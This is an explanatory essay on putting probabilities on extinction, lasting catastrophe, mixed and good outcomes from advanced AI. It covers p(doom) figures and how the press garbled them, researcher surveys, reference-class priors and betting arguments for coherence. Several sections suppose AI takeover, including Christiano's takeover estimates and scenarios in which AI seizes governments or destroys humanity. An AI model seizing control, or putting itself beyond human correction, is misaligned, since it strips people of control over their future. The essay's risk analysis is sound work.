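# Putting probabilities on extinction, good outcomes and mixed outcomes from advanced AI

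## What it means to put a probability on the future of AI

Advanced AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as human experts. People disagree enormously about where it might lead. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Herb Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun rates it as far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Forecasting the outcome means stating how likely each possible ending is, usually as a percentage. The best-known such figure is p(doom), informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

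In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he put off thinking about the question partly because he was afraid of the answer. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had given up mathematical research for AI safety just after receiving a Fields Medal, asked him to advise a new institute on the subject. Gowers agreed and decided that he should think harder about it. He started with his own long-held objection that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us.

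The 30% in Gowers's question is hypothetical, but the question gives his worry the form of a forecast, with an event (AI kills everyone), a deadline (five years) and a number. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) traces the demand for a defined event and a deadline to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who found that many experts made predictions too vague for anyone to hold against them. For example, a forecaster who says "Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis" without defining "soon" or "crisis" can hardly be wrong.

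In his reluctance, Gowers also conflates two questions: how likely extinction is, and what he would owe his grandson if it were likely. The second is a good reason to want an answer to the first, but it isn't evidence about what that answer is. The probability, once estimated, does inform the decision. Gowers notes that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This assumes a world population of a little over eight billion and a cut of 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If they instead cut a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 9.99%, the expected number would be about 800,000.

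He also says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. Someone that uncertain can still make a forecast, because a probability is a way to express uncertainty.

### Probability for something that happens only once

The probability that a person gives for extinction from advanced AI is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expect something, given what they know. It can't be measured by counting results over many trials, as the chance of rolling a six can, because nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI. Two people can give different probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake, because they know different things or weigh them differently.

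People use such numbers all the time in sport. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of someone who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning a match, though the two sides have never met and there are no past results to count. The 20% is easiest to understand as a price. To this person, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the team wins and nothing if it loses is worth 0.20 × 1 dollar, or 20 cents. They should be glad to buy it at 15 cents and glad to sell it at 25 cents. Their probability is the price at which they would be indifferent between buying and selling, here 20 cents, divided by the 1 dollar payout.

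Bookmakers express probabilities as odds. The buyer of the 20-cent ticket risks 20 cents to gain 80, which is 4 to 1 against. A probability p corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against, so 10% is 9 to 1 against and 50% is even money. Odds make it easier to see the difference between small risks that look close as percentages, such as 1% (99 to 1 against) and 0.1% (999 to 1 against).

This is hard to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to collect. A selfish buyer should pay nothing for the ticket however likely he thinks extinction is, so his price would not reveal his beliefs. The usual solution is to imagine that someone outside the world settles the bet in a currency that still has value there. Another is to compare extinction with a draw from a bag. Suppose someone is asked which is more likely, that AI kills everyone within ten years or that a ball drawn blindly from a bag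 of 100, 10 of them red, is red. They should replace some red balls with white ones if they find the red ball more likely, or some white balls with red ones if they find extinction more likely, and then compare again. When they can no longer choose, the share of red balls is their probability.

The same explainer points out that people's probabilities drift with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new, so it would be a mistake to read much into a move from 8% on Monday to 11% on Friday. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "just making a wild guess", according to Scribner. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) is not a statistic, since nobody has measured or calculated anything. That description is correct, because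 a subjective probability is a fact about the person who holds it. Whether such a hunch deserves any weight is a separate dispute.

### Why the numbers must sum to 1

Suppose advanced AI must lead to exactly one of three outcomes: extinction, a mixed outcome or a good outcome. Someone gives these probabilities of 10%, 40% and 60%. None of the numbers looks foolish by itself, but a person who means them should be willing to pay 10 cents, 40 cents and 60 cents for three tickets that each pay 1 dollar if their outcome happens. The tickets cost $1.10 together and only one of them will pay, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents.

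| What happens | Paid for all three tickets | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Mixed outcome | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Good outcome | $1.10 | $1.00 | −$0.10 |

The buyer has paid $1.10 and will get back $1.00 whatever happens. If the three prices had summed to 90 cents, anyone selling at those prices would have taken in 90 cents and owed a dollar whatever happened. Only prices that sum to exactly $1 protect both buyer and seller from a guaranteed loss. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s built theories of subjective probability on this kind of argument, and philosophers call a set of probabilities coherent if it avoids such losses.

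People can easily give incoherent probabilities because they tend to consider these questions one at a time, extinction in one conversation and abundance in another. The quickest fix is to divide each figure by the total, which gives roughly 9%, 36% and 55%. That assumes all three were inflated in the same proportion, but the arithmetic shows only that at least one is too high. If the 10% was carefully considered and the 60% reflected a passing good mood, the 60% should come down to 50%.

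Coherence also limits how two probabilities can relate. Extinction by 2036 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2050, because extinction by the earlier date is also extinction by the later one. Nor can it be more probable than the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2036. These checks are easy to apply but weak. Someone who gives 98% to extinction and 1% each to the good and mixed outcomes is coherent, and so is someone who gives 98% to the good outcome and 1% to each of the others. Judging which of them is closer to the truth requires some comparison with events, which is the subject of calibration.

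### Probabilities with an "if" in them

Many of the figures people quote are conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, posted a p(doom) of 50% in October 2026, conditional on someone creating superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In betting terms, this is a 50-cent ticket that the seller refunds if nobody builds superintelligence.

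To get from there to a plain probability of doom, one has to say how likely the condition is:

P(doom) = P(doom if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(doom if none) × P(none)

Two readers might both accept Irving's 50% chance of doom if superintelligence arrives and a 1% chance if only lesser systems do. If the first thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving in the period they care about, their overall chance of doom is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 21%. If the second puts the chance of arrival at 90%, their overall figure is about 45%. They would probably argue about how dangerous AI is, even though they disagree only about how likely superintelligence is to arrive in that period.

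A probability can also be conditional on what people do. Scribner prints a chart from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland that gives experts' estimates of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 under "the current business path". The highest estimate is 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. An expert could stand by that figure and still expect less harm if she thought governments would step in. Quoting the figure without its condition makes a warning about one course of action look like a prediction that the world will follow it.

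### Why numbers rather than words

People can agree that extinction is "a real possibility" while having very different odds in mind. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent of the CIA, describes a similar case. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts, Kent among them, wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what the phrase meant, and Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and found that it had hidden a wide disagreement. One had meant about 20 to 80, another about 80 to 20, and the rest somewhere in between.

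Kent's remedy was a table that matched words to ranges of probability, with "probable" meaning 75%, give or take about 12 points. But readers who have not seen the table will supply their own ranges. Andrew Mauboussin and Michael Mauboussin (2018) asked about 1,700 people to put percentages on common expressions for *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* Most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%, a spread similar to the one Kent had found among professionals who had drafted the text together.

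Describing the future of AI in words can hide disagreement. *What is "p(doom)"?* observes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another, so the two could seem to agree when they don't. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war ranks two events without giving a probability for either, so readers who want a number for the first must supply their own estimate for the second. Numbers can look more exact than the thinking behind them, but forecasters can partly address this by rounding or giving a range. "Somewhere between 5% and 20%" tells a reader much more than "a real possibility" does.

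### How p(doom) reached the headlines

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a sceptical programmer, on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected they were seeking attention. The term was used mostly by AI researchers and readers of such forums until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton left Google with a warning about the technology, and the New York Times wrote about a "morbid new statistic" in Silicon Valley.

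The general public encountered p(doom) in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems act as people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes the post at length. CBS News put the figure in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and two weeks later Harford called p(doom) "suddenly mainstream".

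News reports soon attributed Hubinger's number to someone else. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credited Coxon with a 10% chance within ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed it to an unnamed Anthropic "whistleblower" and changed the deadline to 2030. Coxon's post contains no percentage. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is imprecise in the same way as the "serious possibility" that troubled Kent. Reporters probably merged the two posts, taking the number from Hubinger's and the date from Coxon's. Even Shendruk, who quotes Hubinger correctly, restates his forecast a few lines later as destruction by 2030.

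The slip in the date changes the forecast considerably. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over the ten years to September 2036 would be only about 4% by the middle of 2030, and 10% by the middle of 2030 would be about 24% over the full ten years. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger also called the danger from existing models low, so his own forecast probably puts even less of the risk before 2030. And ">10%" is only a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 60%. It was also a personal view, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes, and not an estimate by Anthropic.

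Still, Hubinger named an event and a deadline, so his forecast can be compared with others. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock and others, in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050. If everyone dies by 2036, a billion people have died by 2050, so anyone who shares Hubinger's view must put that chance above 10% and can't coherently accept the project's forecast as well.

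Most p(doom) figures can't be compared even to this extent. Scribner writes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Fridman's p(doom) of about 10% looks almost identical to Hubinger's, but if it covers the whole future, his figure for the next decade must be lower, perhaps much lower.

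## Defining extinction, good outcomes and mixed outcomes

Probabilities have to sum to 1 only if the outcomes form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must happen. Extinction, mixed and good outcomes don't form a partition. Suppose AI systems take control of every government and army in 2040, and from then on keep eight billion people alive, healthy and powerless. That isn't extinction, few would call it good, and people who say "mixed" usually mean something much milder. A human dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories either. Someone who gives extinction 10% and divides the other 90% between mixed and good probably hasn't considered how likely these futures are.

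A fourth class makes room for them:

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain alive |
| Lasting catastrophe short of extinction | Humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future or most of what it values |
| Mixed outcome | Humanity survives and keeps some control, with large gains and serious lasting losses side by side |
| Good outcome | Humanity survives and people are, on the whole, much better off, without serious lasting losses |

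The four definitions overlap in places and leave a gap. A future that fits more than one belongs to the first it fits in the order listed, so a rich world with no control over its future counts as a lasting catastrophe. If advanced AI arrives and life goes on much as before, or gets somewhat worse with no large gains in return, none of the four strictly applies. The easiest way to close this gap is to count as mixed any future in which humanity survives and keeps some control but which isn't good.

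The classes sort futures by how they end, whatever the cause. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) instead sorts bad scenarios by cause, into families such as catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, and concentration of power among a few people. It describes these families as overlapping, so their probabilities can't simply be added. For example, a small group might use AI to seize power and then lose control of the AI, and a forecaster who summed the families would count that future twice.

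### Hard cases

An AI could run the economy, the courts and the armed forces while everyone is healthy, rich and content. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, offers a useful test for judging such an outcome. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions, as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The outcome is therefore a lasting catastrophe, however pleasant, if people couldn't take the decisions back. If they could, they have only delegated those decisions, and the outcome may be good.

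Many people will object to that word, since most of us already live under forces we can't control and might happily trade a vote for good health. The argument for keeping it is that if the AI began to treat people worse in 2300, nobody could do anything about it. Forecasters can still count contented captivity as mixed, but they should say so beside the number, because this case may account for a lot of probability.

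Suppose humans keep the solar system and AI takes the rest of the universe. The people living here might be far better off than anyone is today. But the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the galaxy, so humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have reached. This outcome belongs in the mixed class because it combines a large gain with a large permanent loss. That assumes humans can hold on to the solar system, because if they keep it only as long as the AI allows, they have lost control of their future.

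The case in which most people die but civilisation recovers fits the four classes worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, as Europe recovered from the Black Death. It reserves "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover its full potential. So a pandemic that killed five billion people, followed by two centuries of rebuilding, would be a mixed outcome, in the same class as a world of abundance and high unemployment. That seems absurd to anyone wondering whether their family will survive. It is better to keep the class and give a separate probability that most people die. This probability overlaps with those of the four classes, so it must not be added to them.

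A tyranny that eventually ends raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagines a thousand years under a "Cyber-Caligula", after which humanity gets another chance. The commenter argues that this isn't irreversible, because the long-run future is still almost certainly utopian. That follows if permanence is the test, but about forty generations would live and die under the tyranny.

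The same commenter thinks an oligarchy kept stable by AI is much more likely. Suppose its subjects are rich. Humans are still literally in control, but only a few hundred of them. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, and a permanent oligarchy belongs in the lasting catastrophe class for the same reason. If ordinary people still have functioning courts or a real prospect of replacing their rulers, the outcome is mixed. Someone who gives such regimes a 20% chance could move their p(doom) by 20 percentage points just by classifying them differently.

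Grey and Segerie also describe people who are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, because AI does everything meaningful better than they can. An otherwise good outcome counts as mixed if that loss lasts.

### What each number must state besides the outcome

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* that mixes very different forecasts. Its entry for Hinton covers extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. Its entry for Christiano covers cumulative risk once AI reaches human level, and its entry for LeCun is "less likely than an asteroid", with no date. Readers can't rank these three forecasts by their numbers alone. To make their probabilities comparable, forecasters have to give a deadline and say whether they assume that someone builds advanced AI and whether they allow for future efforts to prevent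 harm.

Hubinger's forecast runs to a calendar date, September 2036. Some forecasters instead count from the arrival of powerful AI. That is reasonable, but comparing their forecasts with his requires a separate forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

Extinction is final, but a good outcome in 2050 might be followed by extinction in 2060. Moving the deadline later can therefore lower the probability of a good outcome, but it cannot lower the probability of extinction. Deadlines also complicate the word "lasting", because nobody in 2050 can observe that a loss is permanent. A forecast of lasting loss by 2050 has to mean that humanity will by then have suffered a loss it will never reverse.

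The second requirement matters most to people who expect advanced AI to arrive late, or never. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. A researcher who thought advanced AI was lethal but 40 years away should have answered close to zero, the same as a colleague who thought it was harmless. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by assuming that someone builds advanced AI, in which case the four classes sum to 100%, or by dropping that assumption and adding a fifth outcome, no advanced AI by the deadline.

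Efforts at prevention can make an even larger difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, says in *The Problem* that its research leadership would put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive near-term policy response. Their overall probability, which allows for such a response, could be much lower.

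A low number can mislead too. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Another comment notes that it makes no sense to cite such forecasts as a reason not to regulate. If the 5% estimate depends on regulation, it can't show that regulation is unnecessary.

A complete forecast might read: "If someone builds advanced AI by 2050, there is a 10% chance that no humans will be alive at the end of 2075. This estimate allows for whatever people do to make the AI safe."

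### Christiano's overlapping figures

Christiano's figures show how much a single p(doom) can leave out. In 2023 he said on a podcast that he put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at roughly 10% to 20%. Al-Sibai reported the remark in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, a headline that gives only the upper figure. Christiano published a fuller list that April, after seeing people misinterpret numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

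| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

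Adding the three headline figures gives 88%, which would seem to leave only 12% for everything else. But they overlap. The 46% already includes the whole of the 22%, and 11 of the 20 points for mass death are takeovers as well. Takeovers in which most people survive must account for 22 − 11 = 11%, and futures with none of these disasters for 100 − 46 = 54%. Rearranged so that each future appears once, the figures are:

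| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover, most people survive, future irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |
| Total | 100% |

This is only an approximate partition, because Christiano counted the deaths only if they occurred within ten years but set no time limit on takeovers. He said, though, that almost all of his takeover probability fell within those ten years.

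Christiano's list doesn't match the four classes exactly. The first four rows cover extinction and lasting catastrophe together, at 46%. But by "most" Christiano meant more than half of humanity, so extinction could have any share up to 20%, leaving between 26% and 46% for lasting catastrophe. He had treated mass death without a takeover as nearly the same as extinction, and conceded that this was imprecise when a reader asked. The remaining 54% covers both mixed and good outcomes, and the list doesn't divide it between them, so it would be wrong to quote him as giving a 54% chance of a good future.

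All these figures allow for people doing their best to prevent harm. When a reader asked what would happen if no one tried to avoid a takeover, Christiano raised his probability of a takeover by human-built AI from 15% to about 50%. A journalist could therefore have accurately reported his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22%, 46% or 50%, depending on the event and the condition. He said to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50% one day and 33% another.

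In September 2026, Christiano, newly on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gave no number (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In lectures that November, he described a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years and said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover something like a coin flip. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

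Christiano's newer 50% assumes a reckless course, so it isn't directly comparable with his earlier 22%. In 2023 he had already said about 50% for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. These conditions aren't identical, but they are close enough to suggest that his view of reckless development has changed little. But his view of the timing has changed a great deal. The 22% had no calendar date, and he now gives roughly half that probability to a single year. The newer statements don't update the 20% for mass death or the 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, so they can't be used to redo the partition.

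### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In one question, respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

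In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Someone who answers 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, from best to worst, counts as an optimist but gives a 10% chance to something like extinction. The headline "most AI researchers are optimistic" would leave out that 10% chance, which a worried reader would most want to know about.

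Unlike the four classes, the five outcomes depend only on how good or bad a future is. A respondent who imagined contented humans under permanent AI rule could reasonably have called that future "on balance good". The answers do not show how many did.

AI Impacts also asks directly about extinction, in several versions. In 2023 different respondents got different wordings:

| Event (2023 survey) | Median | Mean |
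|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second event can't be more probable than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Nobody answered both versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any one person's. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture.

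AI Impacts began the latest round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a response rate of about 10%. The sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

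The doubling of the median overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. With all three wordings pooled, 51% of respondents in the latest round gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the pooled median would have dropped below 10% and the mean would barely have moved. Rewording the question also produced a jump at least as large in 2023. The doubling is some evidence that researchers have become more worried, but the spread of answers is much more striking. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of researchers put the risk at or below 1% and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

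Even the 10% is a response to a question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, so it covers most of the top two classes together, not extinction alone. The question set no deadline and didn't mention what people might do to prevent either outcome.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience survey at Harvard. The organisers adapted AI Impacts' question and added a parenthesis about AI being "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The added word may have raised it, but people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already, and they answered more than two years after the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Comparing the two surveys therefore can't isolate the effect of the wording. In an adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, a broader definition and a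 longer horizon together closed much of the gap between the two groups.

### How good is good?

Most of this work on definitions has focused on bad outcomes. In 2023 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sketched five possible futures that give good outcomes more attention. They first ask whether AI progress stalls, then whether civilisation continues in a form we would recognise, and then whether the result is good or bad.

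| Future | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI matters, but falls well short of expectations | Outside the four, since advanced AI never arrives |
| Futurama | AI changes life about as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better, and remains a human tool | Good |
| AI-Dystopia | The same technology entrenches surveillance and inequality | Mixed, or lasting catastrophe if nobody can ever undo it |
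| Singularia | AI far surpasses humans and looks after them like a benevolent god | Good if humans can take the decisions back, otherwise lasting catastrophe |
| Paperclipalypse | AI just as powerful pursues goals of its own and destroys humanity | Extinction |

Futurama and Singularia are both good, but life in them would be so different that someone might welcome one and dread the other. The sketch also makes it easier to see what two people disagree about. One may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough for Singularia, while the other expects it to be that powerful but doubts it will be benevolent. The sketch's weakness is that every world except AI-Fizzle is clearly good or clearly bad. It leaves out worlds with both large gains and serious losses, which may well be the most likely.

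The philosopher William MacAskill measures the good end differently. In 2025 he distinguished surviving, which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if we do survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future, as a share of that best, is then

Expected value = P(surviving) × expected flourishing if we survive

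Suppose the chance of surviving is 80%, and a future in which we survive is on average 10% as good as it could be. Multiplying the two gives 8%. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. If we instead made the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival, it would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, and people can reasonably doubt whether anyone knows what the best feasible future is, let alone how far short of it we are likely to fall. Some people who expect extinction also object that the two factors may not be separable. If an AI that only roughly shares human values would still kill everyone, just more slowly, then getting those values right is part of surviving.

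For a personal forecast, the important difference is that the good class here compares the future with life today, while MacAskill compares it with what humanity could have had. A person could coherently give a 60% chance to a good outcome and still expect humanity to miss most of what was possible. If humans kept only the solar system, the people living there might be delighted, but nearly everything could be lost on MacAskill's measure, depending on what the AI did with the other stars. Today is the better baseline for someone who wants to know what sort of life their grandchildren will have. MacAskill's measure is better suited to deciding how much effort to put into improving the very long-term future.

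## Finding a starting number without a precedent

When a builder promises to finish an extension by Christmas, the homeowner could study the plans or ask how the builder's last 20 jobs went. If 15 ran late, 75% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that this one will too. The homeowner might then lower it a little if the job is simple. The 20 jobs are a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question. The 75% is a base rate, which is how often the event happened in that class.

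Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that estimates based on past cases are much more likely to be realistic than estimates based on the details of a plan. Zachary Freitas-Groff cites both claims in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023).

Everyone would pick roughly the same class for the extension, but the starting number for extinction from AI depends on which class you choose. The base rate is a small fraction of 1% if you class advanced AI with other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids, and about 50% if you class it with the arrival of humans among mammoths and giant sloths.

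### Six reference classes

Freitas-Groff, an economist, derived a prior from each of six reference classes (groups of comparable cases). A prior is a probability to start from before considering arguments specific to AI. He gives the most weight to the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those around it. About half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. So he also divides the 50% by 8, which gives about 6%, and by the roughly 450 primate species, which gives about 0.1%. Humans also took thousands of years to do this damage, so for the first fifty years of superhuman AI he averages the estimates from two assumptions. One is that AI would move as slowly as a biological species and cause no extinctions in that time. The other is that it would think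 fast enough to do in fifty years all the damage humans did over thousands.

He went through a list of past inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. If there were n of these and none killed everyone, his formula gives the next one a probability of 1/(2 + 2n) of doing so. Nine broad categories of threatening invention would give 1/20, or 5%. Counting individual inventions lowers this to about 0.6%.

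He considers existing AI systems and product defects the least informative reference classes. For AI systems, he extrapolated from deaths in a database of AI incidents to an incident that kills eight billion people, although none of the curves he tried fitted the data. For product defects, his estimates range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, to about 1 in 5 billion, the chance that a given piece of meat is defective and kills someone.

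| Reference class | Extinction within 50 years (average) | Share of resources captured within 50 years (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
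| Product defects | 2.3% | not estimated |

His estimates of the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. His tables cover the first fifty years after such AI appears, so the range makes most sense as conditional on somebody building it soon.

His average ranges from about 0.03% to 4% because he averaged in two ways. Suppose one class gives 50% and another gives 0.005%. The ordinary average is about 25%. The other method averages the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root, which turns even odds and 19,999 to 1 against into about 141 to 1 against, or 0.7%. The ordinary average is better for someone who thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, since it follows from the rule for combining conditional probabilities. It also makes alarming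 classes hard to dismiss, because anyone who gives the megafauna class even a one-in-ten chance of being the right comparison has to start at 5% or more.

A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested a closer comparison with what happened to other human species when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Freitas-Groff had already looked into this and found that perhaps one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, died out because of us, which would give a starting number of about 6%. He left the comparison out because the evidence was too unclear.

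### Why the figures for control are higher

The same exercise gave a range of 5% to 60% for AI control over the resources that humans now have, with an average of about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that this range was so much higher than the one for extinction.

History contains many cases of one group capturing a large share of resources, but none of human extinction. Humans use about half of the world's land, although most other species survive. Corporations hold more than half of the world's assets, and governments spend a large part of national income. No invention has ended the world, but several have transformed it, so a base rate for transformation starts from a count above zero.

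The two ranges also measure different things. Control comes in degrees, unlike extinction, so a future in which AI runs a fifth of the economy adds only to the second figure. Control in this sense doesn't have to be bad, either. Freitas-Groff explained to a reader that he takes the 5% to 60% as the share of civilisation's future value that will depend on what AI systems do. If humans tell those systems what to do, people could keep their autonomy even at 60%. His own rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of our future. It would therefore be a mistake to use 5% to 60% as the probability of a lasting catastrophe.

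The average given for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, but the range it is supposed to summarise starts at 34.3%, so the average reflects either an unexplained adjustment or a mistake. Freitas-Groff describes the whole exercise as rough.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Freitas-Groff's formula for inventions is a variant of a much older one. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession gives the probability that it happens in the next trial as

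(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed counts. Its estimate is therefore never zero, which makes it tempting to use for events that have never happened.

No technology has yet caused human extinction, so s = 0. The obvious choice is to count each year as one trial, but the forecaster has to decide which year to start from. The fifty-year figures below come from multiplying together the chances of surviving each year, with n rising by one every year.

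| Counting from | Years (n) | Extinction next year | Extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 1/83, or 1.2% | 38% |
| The origin of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | about 1 in 300,000 | about 0.02% |

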